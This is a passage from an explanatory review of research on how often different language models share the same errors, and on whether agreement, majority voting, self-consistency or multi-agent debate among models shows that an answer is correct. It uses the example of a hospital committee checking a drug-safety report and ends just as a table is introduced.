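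Kohli took 1,000 items from each of three datasets in which 100 people had labelled every item. In two of them, MNLI and SNLI, the judge reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, the judge picks the better of two explanations for a story. For all three, Kohli counted the answer most people gave as correct. In a fourth test, RewardBench, the judge picks the better of two replies to a user, and the correct answers come from the test's own answer key.

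| Dataset | Mean error correlation | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

The panel never clearly beat its best member. That comparison slightly favours the single judge, since identifying the best one requires an answer key. But Kohli also found that, for six of the nine members, removing just that member improved the panel's performance on MNLI.

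All nine judges agreed on 319 of the MNLI items and were right on 290 of them, or 90.9%. When at least one judge dissented, the majority was right 63.1% of the time. Unanimous verdicts were therefore more reliable, but about one in eleven was still wrong. Kohli calculates that nine independent judges of this accuracy would almost never all agree on a wrong answer.

Weighting the judges' votes better barely helped. On MNLI, the panel was 72.0% accurate, while independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Weighting the judges by their measured accuracy raised the panel only to 72.2%. Across the four datasets, the best stable method closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges. A method that also used the correlations between judges closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but made results on AlphaNLI worse. Kohli didn't test the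 Ising models that improved Balasubramanian and colleagues' results by 7 to 10 points.

Changing the prompt or raising the temperature to 0.5 barely changed the correlation. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456.

The study's main weakness is its answer key, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. All nine judges were wrong on 51 MNLI items, and 36 of these came from the third of the sample with the most human disagreement. On average, 35% of people had chosen the same answer as the panel on those 51 items, so some of the "errors" are defensible readings. But ambiguity can't explain all the shared errors, because the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed. Ten human labels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes, if the people who gave them were interchangeable.

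The models are also old by now. None of the nine came out in 2026, and GPT-4o dates from 2024.

### Facts, estimates and forecasts

A drug report makes factual claims and gives numbers, so writing one is quite different from choosing between labels. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) tested a more similar task by asking four models 3,000 yes/no questions about the features of 300 writing systems. All four gave the same wrong answer to 172 questions (5.7%). At that rate, four models would all be wrong about the same 17 or so of the drug report's 300 claims, though they would probably make fewer mistakes about a common drug than about rare scripts.

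Averaging several numerical estimates helps if some are too high and others too low. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on Fermi estimates, which are rough calculations of unknown quantities. The models tended to err in the same direction on the same questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.83, which fell to between 0.64 and 0.67 when the researchers limited the influence of extreme quantities.

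Models also tend to make similar errors when forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77. The paper cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters, but those figures come from earlier research, so the comparison is loose.

### Does correlation still rise with accuracy?

Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. CAPA was higher in the more accurate groups. Kim and colleagues found a similar trend, but the two findings are not fully independent because both studies used the Hugging Face leaderboard. Results from Helm provide separate support for the trend.

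The trend could partly be an artefact of the tests. Accurate models get fewer questions wrong, and a larger share of those questions may have a mistake in the answer key. If two models both give the right answer to such a question, the researchers will record a shared error. An audit of the Fermi questions flagged 5.5% as possibly having a wrong answer in the key, but removing them barely changed the models' average errors. No similar check has settled whether wrong keys contribute to the trend on the leaderboards.

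The strongest ("frontier") models still seem to share many errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), a panel of GPT, Claude and Grok judges was more accurate on RewardBench than a panel of open-weight (downloadable) models, but the average correlation between its judges' errors was 0.36 higher. Frontier judges from different companies had an error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between Gemini judges. Frontier and open-weight judges shared fewer errors with each other than within their own groups. Mixing the two groups therefore makes votes more independent, but the paper found that it doesn't always produce the most accurate majority.

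*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 15 frontier models on two sets of questions and found average correlations between pairs of models' errors of 0.46 and 0.38. All 15 models were wrong on 16 of 480 questions in one set and 6 of 200 in the other, or about 3% of each. A Gaussian copula like the one Turkmen and colleagues used predicted from the average correlations that all 15 would be wrong on only 0.1% and 0.5% of questions. Part of the gap may arise because the calculation used correlations between errors, while a copula needs the correlations between hidden scores, which are higher. An average over pairs also may not reveal a small group of questions that every model gets wrong. The gap remained when the researchers kept only one model per company.

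*HalluScore* (2026) measured how often pairs of models invent facts in answer to the same questions. GPT-5 had the lowest overlap with most other models, often below 35%, while two Qwen models overlapped by 69.8%. These percentages aren't adjusted for how often each model invents facts, so a low overlap doesn't necessarily mean that two models make different mistakes. A model that rarely invents facts can have a low overlap with a weaker model even if the weaker model also gets those same questions wrong.

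There is good evidence that the best models' errors are highly correlated, but it is less certain that this correlation keeps rising as models become more accurate. The clearest recent evidence for a rise comes from one benchmark and doesn't separate the effect of accuracy from the effects of other traits frontier models share.

### Similar wording is not the same as similar error

The studies so far used short answers because those are easier to score. The closest evidence for longer text comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), which gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests from real conversations, such as writing a motto or a product description. Each model answered every request 50 times.

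The researchers compared the answers using embeddings, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar content get similar lists. The highest possible similarity is 1, which means that the lists point in the same direction. When one model answered the same request repeatedly, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both began a description of iPhone cases with "Elevate your iPhone with our". When asked for a metaphor about time, most models chose a river.

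Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argued that much of this similarity comes from answering the same request. Jiang and colleagues had compared it with the similarity between answers to unrelated requests, which is only 0.1 to 0.2, though they note that this isn't a matched baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 even between answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, such as time as a river and time as a thief.

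Some convergence remained after this correction. Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded a similarity of 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. In Schaeffer and colleagues' own test of 15 newer models, 80.5% of the metaphors about time included a river. But neither group has a reliable human baseline, and people have compared time to a river since antiquity.

Schaeffer and colleagues also found that asking for an unusual metaphor, or telling the model to avoid what most models would write, reduced the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48% to about 35%. These prompts did not clearly increase the number of different ideas.

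None of these figures measures shared error, because a metaphor can't be false. Two drafts of the drug report might use almost the same words because both are correct, or they might describe the drug's safety in pregnancy in completely different words while repeating the same outdated claim. To measure shared error in long reports, these studies would have had to split each draft into atomic claims, check every claim against evidence and record which false claims recur across models, but none of them did.

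### Why models make the same mistakes

Overlapping training data is the most obvious explanation for shared mistakes. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) offers some indirect evidence from code in which models referred to components that don't exist in Rust, a programming language. More than one model invented the same module name in 55% of cases, compared with 25% for other kinds of invented component. The paper suggests that module names are missing from the pre-training data, the huge body of text a model first learns from, so different models fill the gaps in similar ways.

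Invented references, by contrast, often don't recur when the same model is asked again, so repeated calls can expose them. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) asked several models for academic references and repeated each request three times. References that appeared in only one of a model's three runs matched a real publication 28.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% for those that appeared in at least two.

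Models may also learn mistakes from one another, since developers sometimes train on text that other models wrote. Jiang and colleagues list this as a possible cause of similar output, but companies keep their training details secret. The near-identical errors of text-unicorn and Palmyra are consistent with a hidden connection, but they don't show what kind. Goel and colleagues excluded pairs from the same developer to limit this effect, but that doesn't remove pairs in which one model was trained on a competitor's output.

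Models may also make the same mistakes because they go through similar post-training, in which developers train them further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. Goel and colleagues found that models' errors grew more alike as accuracy rose, and that this trend was stronger in models trained this way. They also found that using a different network design, Mamba, may not be enough to make errors more diverse.

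Models sometimes make the same errors because they misunderstand the task in the same way. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026) asked models to guess regression coefficients, which describe how one factor relates to an outcome when the other factors stay fixed. Claude Opus 4.7's errors had correlations of 0.96 and 0.97 with those of two Gemini models, though over only 34 coefficients. This seems to be partly because the models guessed the simple association, without holding the other factors fixed. When the researchers removed this pattern, the correlations fell on real datasets but persisted in a randomised test. Models writing a drug report could make the same mistake by blaming the drug for heart attacks that occurred because its users were older.

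Finally, hard questions may account for some shared mistakes, as Eckhardt and Lee proposed for joint failures in software, but they don't seem to account for most of them. Kohli used human disagreement to measure difficulty and found that it explained only about 7% of the panel's shortfall on MNLI. With finer levels of difficulty, it explained at most about a third on any of the three datasets. Goel and colleagues found that models were only slightly more similar on harder questions.

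These results don't rule out difficulty, because what is hard for people may be easy for models and vice versa. If a hard question is defined as one that most models get wrong, difficulty accounts for much of the correlation by definition, but this doesn't explain why the models fail. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) offers a way to separate some of these effects. To judge whether two models are unusually alike, it uses all the other models to estimate how often wrong answers to each question coincide. Agreement above that level is specific to the pair, and may come from a common origin or similar training.

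Whether two models come from the same company has little effect on how often they make the same mistakes, which suggests that the causes are industry-wide. In Kohli's panel, pairs from the same family had a correlation only 0.05 higher than other pairs, and each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different companies. The Fermi study found no clear difference between families either. Shared web data, similar post-training and inherently difficult questions could all produce this pattern. To separate these causes, researchers would have to train models that differ in only one ingredient, which is expensive at the scale of frontier models.

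The hospital committee can choose a panel without knowing the cause. It could test each candidate model on a few hundred drug-safety claims already known to be true or false, then calculate the correlation between the models' errors. Kohli's estimate of the effective number of votes stabilized after 200 to 300 items.

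## When does agreement among models show that an answer is right?

Correlated errors make agreement weaker evidence, but not worthless. Studies of voting on real questions have reached opposite conclusions. In one study, a panel chose far better answers to competition mathematics than repeated samples from one model did. In another, 25 samples were no more accurate than one. Much of the conflict arises because the researchers asked different kinds of questions and compared voting with different alternatives.

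### Repeated samples from one model

Self-consistency, introduced by Wang and colleagues in 2022, samples several chains of reasoning from one model and picks the most common final answer. They reported large gains on school word problems, and Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, calls it well established that the method raises accuracy. School mathematics now leaves little room for improvement. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, found that a vote among 12 samples from Qwen3-235B was right on 96.7% of 1,319 such problems. Choosing a correct answer whenever at least one sample contained it would have raised that to 97.9%.

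Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem 40% of the time and each of six wrong answers 10% of the time. One sample is usually wrong, but with enough samples the right answer wins a vote, because it is four times as common as any other. If the model instead gives the right answer 40% of the time and one wrong answer 50% of the time, extra samples make that wrong answer more likely to win. Voting removes scattered errors and settles on whatever answer the model is most likely to give. Liu tested this kind of voting, called self-consistency, on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a US mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Accuracy levelled off after about eight samples and was 43.3% with 32 samples.

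Developers also use the share of samples that agree as a measure of confidence. Ding audited this practice using 265,000 samples from GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions, mini and nano. Fifty-three participants in a university course had drawn the samples, 50 per question. The table gives results for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. The rows cover different but overlapping sets of questions.

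| Model | Results with at least 80% agreement | Majority answer wrong among those | Majority answer wrong overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 62% | 36% | 48% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning step by step | 59% | 28% | 42% |
| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 48% | 52% |

GPT-4.1's samples agreed with each other most often, but their agreement was the least informative. The chance of a wrong answer was 52% overall and still 48% when at least 40 of the 50 samples matched. Some of this agreement came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1's majority answer kept the same content on only 56% of the questions.

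The participants wrote their own prompts and didn't record the exact model versions. Ding repeated part of the test with fixed versions and again found that GPT-4.1 agreed with itself more than mini did, without being more accurate. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, but a small test of newer models gave a similar result. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of 48 questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong. A few GPQA questions appear to be ambiguous or have a wrong answer key, so the true error rates may be somewhat lower.

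Agreement was more useful for deciding when to stop sampling. A rule that stopped once a consensus had formed used 60% fewer samples without increasing the number of errors.

### Polling models on yes/no questions

Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, tested voting on questions that software can't check automatically. They used five open-weight models with 4 to 235 billion parameters and 335 questions with two possible answers:

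- 100 factual questions from a benchmark called BoolQ
- 100 questions about whether an everyday scenario makes sense
- 35 expert questions from Humanity's Last Exam
- 100 questions about events that happened after the models' training data ended

Each model answered each question 25 times per setting. The researchers combined the answers within each model, then pooled the answers from all five models to get 125 votes per question. They tried five rules for choosing an answer: a plain majority, the answer with the highest stated confidence, votes weighted by confidence, votes weighted by how popular the model expected its answer to be, and the "surprisingly popular" rule.

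The surprisingly popular rule picks the answer that gets more votes than the voters predicted. Suppose 80% of people answer "yes" when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, but on average people predict that 92% will. "No" gets 20% of the votes against a predicted 8%, so the rule picks "no", which is correct because the capital is Harrisburg. The rule works when some voters know the right answer and expect to be outvoted.

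None of the five rules consistently beat a single sample. On BoolQ, majority voting changed the models' accuracy by between −0.1 and +5.9 percentage points, and with only 100 questions, even the largest change could be due to chance. On questions about later events, single samples were right about half the time, so the models had little knowledge for voting to draw on.

*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) found much the same on 94 forecasting questions whose answers no model could have seen in training. The average of 15 models' probabilities fell on the right side of 50% for only 51.1% of the questions. Weights learned from 160 earlier questions favoured models with unusual errors over models with high accuracy. They lowered the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, from 0.313 to 0.241. But always forecasting 50% would score 0.25, so most of the improvement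 may have come from making the forecasts less extreme. The method also needs the answers to the earlier questions.

The results from Humanity's Last Exam are weak evidence about voting in general. The models' single samples were right only 10% to 28% of the time, well below the 50% expected from coin tosses, and Condorcet's theorem predicts that voting lowers accuracy in this situation. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also report that reversing the surprisingly popular rule's answers gave 80% accuracy, which they take as a sign that the rule favored wrong answers. Yet reversing each model's plain majority answers would have given between 71% and 91%, so the problem doesn't seem specific to that rule. All these figures are imprecise because there were only 35 questions.

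The common-sense results look faulty. GPT-oss-20B's single samples were right 62.5% of the time, but its majority vote was right on only 38.9% of questions, and two other models showed similar drops. For both of its figures to hold, GPT-oss-20B must have answered correctly at least 39% of the time, on average, on the questions its majority vote got wrong. Votes that close should often change from one run to the next, but changing the temperature changed the majority answer in only 1.5% of cases on this benchmark. The paper doesn't explain the drops, so they are poor evidence that voting reduces accuracy.

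Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also tested whether models agree on questions that have no right answer. They wrote 10,000 prompts, each containing 32 random characters and a request to choose A, B, C or D. Agreement between some pairs of models reached about 0.35 on Cohen's kappa, a measure that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected from how often each model picks each letter. A shared preference for one letter therefore can't explain the result. The models must have responded similarly to something in the strings, perhaps a B among the characters. This is evidence that models share habits of response as well as knowledge, but it doesn't show how many of their factual errors come from those habits.

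### Choosing among answers to mathematics problems

Liu tested a panel mainly on problems with many possible wrong answers. Qwen3-235B wrote 12 candidate solutions to each problem. DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 then each solved the problem once without seeing the candidates. The software chose the candidate whose final answer agreed with the most of these three models, and broke ties in favor of the answer that appeared most often among the 12 candidates.

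The table shows the percentage of problems answered correctly by this method, by a vote among the 12 candidates, and by a method in which Qwen scored its own candidates from 0 to 10. The first five tests cover mathematics, GPQA covers science, and MMLU-Pro covers many subjects with up to ten options per question.

| Test | Problems | Self-consistency | Qwen's own scores | Panel | Oracle selector |
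|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 36.7 | 30.0 | 56.7 | 56.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 40.0 | 43.3 |
| OlympiadBench | 674 | 65.4 | 62.2 | 72.6 | 79.1 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 95.2 | 93.2 | 96.6 | 98.6 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1,319 | 96.7 | 95.9 | 97.2 | 97.9 |
| GPQA | 198 | 33.3 | 26.3 | 35.9 | 53.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 1,000 | 43.8 | 43.9 | 46.2 | 48.9 |

The 20-point gain on AIME 2024 amounts to six problems. The 7.2-point gain on OlympiadBench is more reliable because that test has 674 problems. The 2.6-point gain on GPQA was not statistically significant. When DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the candidates instead, the panel gained 20 points on AIME 2024 and 6.6 on GPQA, but nothing on AIME 2025.

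A mixed panel could do better only because Claude and Kimi are stronger at mathematics than Qwen. To test this, Liu sampled each of the four models repeatedly, averaged the four results, and compared them with mixed panels of the same size and average accuracy. Mixed panels were 12.5 to 16.7 points more accurate on AIME 2024, but the difference on AIME 2025 and GPQA was only −0.8 to +3.6 points. The most direct evidence that the gain comes from mixing models, rather than from adding stronger ones, is therefore limited to the 30 problems in AIME 2024. Liu also found that errors were less correlated between models from different families (0.47 on average) than between samples from one model (0.68), which is consistent with a gain from mixing.

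The GPQA scores seem too low. When all four models answered directly and voted, they were right on 36.9% of questions, but Ding found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone was right on 63% of a sample of 48. Liu says the grading software compared option letters, but the wrong answers quoted in the paper are written out, such as "1900 kJ/mol". Liu also found that two of the six unanimous "errors" on GPQA were right answers in a format the software didn't recognise. If the software rejected other right answers in the same way, the panel's true accuracy was higher.

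### How often a whole panel gives the same wrong answer

Agreement can't reveal an error that every model on the panel makes. Liu derived a formula for how often this happens, a rate Liu calls the shared-error floor. The formula uses the models' average accuracy (a), the correlation between their errors (ρ), the number of models (M), and the probability (s) that a model, when wrong, gives the wrong answer that other models also tend to give.

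1. Each question has its own probability, p, that a model answers it correctly. Across questions, p follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, with parameters ak and (1 − a)k. Its mean is a and its variance is a(1 − a)/(k + 1). Two models' results have a covariance equal to this variance, so their correlation is 1/(k + 1). Setting k = 1/ρ − 1 makes this equal to ρ.
2. For a given question, the models err independently, so all M are wrong with probability (1 − p)^M. Averaged over the beta distribution, this is the product of ((1 − a)k + j)/(k + j) for j from 0 to M − 1.
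3. Each wrong model gives the shared wrong answer with probability s, so all of them do so with probability s^M.

The floor is the product of the last two results:

Floor = s^M × ∏ ((1 − a)k + j)/(k + j), for j = 0 to M − 1

For three models with an accuracy of 0.8, an error correlation of 0.4 and an s of 0.7, k = 1.5 and (1 − a)k = 0.3. The first model is wrong with probability 0.3/1.5, or 20%. If it is wrong, the second is wrong with probability 1.3/2.5, or 52%, and if both are wrong, the third is wrong with probability 2.3/3.5, or 66%. All three are therefore wrong on 6.8% of questions. Multiplying by 0.7³ gives a floor of about 2.3%. If the errors were independent, the floor would be 0.2³ × 0.7³, or about 0.3%.

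Under the same distribution, all three models are right on 64% of questions and unanimous on about 67%. About 3.5% of their unanimous answers are wrong, compared with 20% of a single model's answers.

The formula assumes s is the same for every question, which probably makes large panels look safer than they are. With ten models and the same inputs, the floor falls to 0.05%, mainly because 0.7¹⁰ is so small. If instead 70% of questions have a misconception shared by every model that errs, and the other 30% have none, the average s is still 0.7, but the floor is 4.8% for three models and 1.2% for ten.

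Liu compared predicted and measured floors on the seven tests. The version that assumed one shared wrong answer per question predicted that the four-model panel would be unanimous and wrong on 41% of MMLU-Pro questions, but the measured figure was 14.3%. After Liu allowed for several popular wrong answers per question, the prediction fell to 15.5%, and the average error across all seven tests fell to 0.9 percentage points. The measured floor was 3.0% on GPQA and 0.4% on MATH-500. Making these predictions requires an answer key to measure a, ρ and s first.

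Unanimous answers were more reliable on mathematics than on other subjects. The panel was unanimous on 85% of MATH-500 problems and right on 99.5% of those. It was also right on all 16 AIME problems where it agreed, but that sample is too small to rule out an error rate as high as 17%. On GPQA, it agreed on only 26 questions and was right on 20, or 22 after correcting the two grading mistakes. On MMLU-Pro, 70% of unanimous answers were right.

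Liu traced the four genuine unanimous errors on GPQA to shared conventions or assumptions. In one, every model gave an energy per mole when the answer key had it per gram. Models writing the drug report could all similarly give a total daily dose when the committee needs a dose per kilogram of body weight.

### Why the studies disagree

#### What the researchers compared the vote with

Whether a majority vote improves accuracy depends on what it is compared with. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions with four options each. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%, so the researchers concluded that majority voting doesn't help. But the 15 models averaged only about 75%, and the vote beat 11 of them.

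Liu mainly compared against repeated samples from one model, and Denisov-Blanch and colleagues mainly compared against a single sample. Neither comparison shows whether a panel beats its best member. On HumanEval+, a programming test, Liu's panel solved 90.9% of problems, while its best member solved 93.3%. Someone who already knows which model is best in a subject may therefore gain nothing from a vote. For someone who doesn't know, the average model is a fairer comparison, and the vote on Colombian law beat that average by about 10 points.

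Manrique and colleagues also report that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and they say that the collective "knows" the answer. The figure doesn't support that claim, because if 15 people guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time. A high score for an oracle selector, which picks the right answer whenever any voter gives it, means little when there are many voters and few options.

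#### How unequal the models were

The models' accuracy on Colombian law ranged from 57.7% to 90.5%, so weaker models could outvote the strongest ones. Liu's panel shows a similar effect on AIME 2024. Removing Qwen or DeepSeek raised the panel's accuracy from 70% to about 77%, which is only two more right answers on 30 problems. Removing Claude or Kimi lowered it to 50%. Liu acknowledges that a vote doesn't beat the strongest member when the members are very unequal.

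Unequal accuracy can't explain why Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found so little benefit from sampling one model repeatedly, since those samples all have the same expected accuracy.

#### Whether wrong answers could differ

Two models that both get a yes/no question wrong must give the same answer, but on an AIME problem they can differ, because there are 999 possible wrong answers. In Ding's data, the same models answered both AIME and GPQA questions. Agreement predicted correctness better on AIME in all six combinations of model and prompt, with rank correlations of 0.31 to 0.59, compared with 0.20 to 0.38 on GPQA. The tests also differ in other ways, so the number of possible answers may not explain the whole gap.

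Models can repeat the same wrong answer even when many answers are possible. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues drew 200 samples per problem from their models on MATH, a set of competition problems. When a model's most frequent answer was wrong, that answer made up 65% to 87% of its wrong answers. On AIME problems, the range was 20% to 63%. When models got the same Colombian law question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

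Denisov-Blanch and colleagues argue instead that voting works in mathematics because an external checker can filter out wrong answers. That can't be the whole explanation, because neither self-consistency nor Liu's panel used such a checker, and on OlympiadBench the panel still chose more right answers.

#### Whether models solved the problem or judged a solution

Models' agreement seems less closely tied to the truth when they are judging. In Liu's test, using Qwen's own scores to choose among its candidate answers gave worse results than a simple vote on five of seven benchmarks. *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) had three models label students' mistakes in mathematics tutoring sessions. On 100 examples, the models' agreement with one another was 0.76 to 0.78 on Cohen's kappa, but their agreement with the labels human experts had settled on was only 0.52 to 0.60. Kohli's nine-judge panel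 also did no better than its best member.

A second model can still be a useful judge if it is more accurate than the model that wrote the answers. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) scored one model's answers by how well they fitted another model's predictions. The scores generally helped separate right answers from wrong ones. But for one pair of models whose accuracy on trivia questions differed by only one percentage point, one version of the score did worse than chance.

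The difference between solving and judging can't explain the negative results on yes/no questions and Colombian law, because the models answered those questions themselves. How they answered may matter more. Liu asked for numbered steps, which gives models more places to make different mistakes, while Denisov-Blanch and colleagues asked for just "yes" or "no". In Ding's data, asking GPT-4.1 mini to reason step by step raised the correlation between agreement and correctness from 0.26 to 0.38 on GPQA but only from 0.55 to 0.58 on AIME, and neither increase is well established.

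The choice of baseline and the number of possible wrong answers best explain why the results differ. The baseline largely accounts for the apparent failure on Colombian law, and the number of possible wrong answers helps to explain why panels did better on mathematics than on yes/no questions.

### What this means for the claims in a report

Most claims in the drug report depend on recalling or looking up a fact, so they resemble the questions on Colombian law more than competition mathematics. Agreement could still be more informative if the software asked several models what percentage of patients had dizziness, rather than whether 21% did. Models that get a yes-or-no question wrong all give the same answer, whereas a model that misplaces a decimal point in a percentage will probably disagree with the others. Models that learned the same outdated figure would still agree on it. None of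 these studies tested this approach on the claims in a long report.

Accuracy on short answers is also a poor guide to accuracy on written ones. GPT-5.4 got 85.9% of Manrique and colleagues' multiple-choice questions right, but its written answers scored only 0.45 for factual agreement with experts' answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, and no model scored higher. Only about half of the laws and rulings that models cited were correct. So a panel whose unanimous multiple-choice answers are right 95% of the time may be less reliable when its members write paragraphs.

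Agreement can help the committee decide what to check first. Suppose the report has 300 claims with open answers, and three models answer them with the accuracy and correlations in the worked example above. All three would agree on about 200 claims and be wrong on about seven of those. On the other 100, the vote would be wrong about 25 times, even if someone correctly settled every case in which all three models gave different answers. Checking a split claim would be about seven times as likely to reveal an error as checking a unanimous one.

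*Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*, the conference version of Denisov-Blanch and colleagues' study, suggests that agreement may be a warning sign that a question needs extra checking. Ding's results favour using disagreement as the warning, because more agreement went with more right answers in all 12 combinations of model, prompt and test. To save calls, Liu had two models answer first and called two more only if they disagreed. This matched the accuracy of the full panel with an average of 2.2 calls per problem on MATH-500 and 3.4 on GPQA.

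A committee that checked only the claims on which the models disagreed would miss the seven that all three models got wrong. To find those, it would also have to check the unanimous claims against the trial reports and the drug's label.

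## Does letting models discuss an answer improve on a vote?

A vote uses only the models' final answers, not their reasoning. If one model has misread a question, seeing another model's reasoning might expose the mistake, so researchers have tried letting models discuss their answers before the vote. They call this multi-agent debate, although the models usually cooperate instead of arguing for opposite sides.

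### How a debate works

Most later studies follow the procedure of Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*:

1. Several copies of a model answer the question independently.
2. The software shows each copy the others' answers and reasoning, and asks for an updated answer.
3. It repeats step 2 for a fixed number of rounds.
4. It takes a majority vote on the final answers.

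In one example, a chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy correctly counted 595 gems, while the other reached 225 by trial and error. After reading the correct solution, the second copy changed its answer to 560, then to 595 after another round.

Du and colleagues had three copies of GPT-3.5 debate their answers for two rounds. On arithmetic, debate was right 81.8% of the time, a majority vote 69.0% and a single call 67.0%. On school mathematics, the figures were 85%, 81% and 77%. Each test had only 100 problems, so the four-point lead over voting in school mathematics could be due to chance. The debate also used at least twice as many calls as the vote. But in some cases every copy began with a wrong answer and the debate still ended with the right one, which a vote on the opening answers could not have done.

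### Debate and voting at the same cost

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) compared debate with voting, using nine model calls per question for each method. Three copies of a model debated for three rounds, or the model answered nine times independently and the software took a vote. The table shows average percent accuracy across 23 open-weight models.

| Task | One call | Debate | Vote |
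|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 91.5 | 90.6 |
| School mathematics | 87.9 | 91.2 | 91.0 |
| Academic knowledge (MMLU) | 69.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 |
| Common sense | 72.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 |

Debate beat a single call on three of the four tasks. Voting did clearly better than debate on common sense and about as well on the other three tasks. Debate also processed 3.4 times as many tokens, because each copy of the model read the others' answers. In a separate test with mixed teams, accuracy rose from 84.6% to 87.2% after the first exchange and hardly changed after that.

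A technical fault initially lowered debate's scores. When a debate filled the context window (the limit on how much text a model can process in one call), some models returned empty answers, which the software marked wrong. Debate trailed voting by 1.8 points before Ferreira and colleagues fixed this and by less than 0.1 afterwards. Earlier studies that didn't check for empty answers may have underestimated debate.

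An earlier comparison looks more favourable to voting. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) tested five copies of a model on questions from seven benchmarks. With Qwen2.5-7B, a vote on the opening answers averaged 76.9%, and the best form of debate averaged 73.8%. The gap comes from arithmetic, where the vote scored 99% and the debate 76%. Without arithmetic, the vote averaged 73.2% and the debate 73.4%. With Llama 3.1-8B, however, voting stayed more than two points ahead even without arithmetic, and it used fewer calls.

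In some tests, however, debate did slightly better than voting. *MADIAVE* (2025) tested GPT-4o on inferring product features that a listing doesn't state. With ten calls each, debate scored 87.9% and voting 86.7%, although the models read more text in debate. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) also found debate slightly ahead on average, with many wins and losses cancelling out. The kind of question may matter too. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites research in which voting rules improved results by 13.2% on reasoning tasks, while consensus rules improved them by 2.8% on knowledge tasks.

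### Why discussion alone may not raise accuracy

Choi and colleagues explain the weak results with a mathematical model in which each copy puts a weight on every possible answer. Suppose a copy has a weight of 6 on the right answer and 4 on a wrong one, so it answers correctly with probability 0.6. Five such copies answer, and each then adds one unit of weight for every answer it sees, including its own. On average three of the five answers are right, so the expected new probability is (6 + 3)/(10 + 5), which is still 0.6. More generally, if the copy's total weight is A, its probability of being right is p and it sees n answers from equally accurate copies:

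Expected new probability = (A × p + n × p)/(A + n) = p

A martingale is a process whose expected next value equals its current value. A debate may strengthen or weaken the right answer, but on average these changes cancel out.

Voting raises accuracy in this model. If each of five copies is right 60% of the time, a majority vote on their initial answers is right 68.3% of the time. If the copies discuss the question for one round before voting, the vote's accuracy falls to 67.5%, because the same five answers have influenced every copy.

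The proof assumes that copies count answers without judging the reasons for them, so it leaves out the main way debate is supposed to help. It still seems to describe small models fairly well, since Choi and colleagues found that the copies' average accuracy stayed roughly the same from round to round.

With Qwen2.5-7B, five rounds of ordinary debate averaged 70.8%, compared with 76.9% for a plain vote. To estimate how much debate could gain if copies never gave up a right answer, another test froze each copy's answer as soon as it was right. The average rose to 82.9%, but this method requires an answer key. A practical version, in which copies kept any answer that matched the majority, reached 75.2%, still below the plain vote.

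### Counting repairs and losses

After reading a peer's answer, a model may correct a mistake or abandon a right answer. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, measured both effects in groups of ten copies of the same model. On difficult academic questions, copies of Qwen2.5-7B abandoned 12.9% of their right answers after reading their peers' answers and corrected 18.9% of their wrong ones.

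The repair rate is higher, but the net effect depends on how many answers were right to begin with. The table applies these rates to 100 answers.

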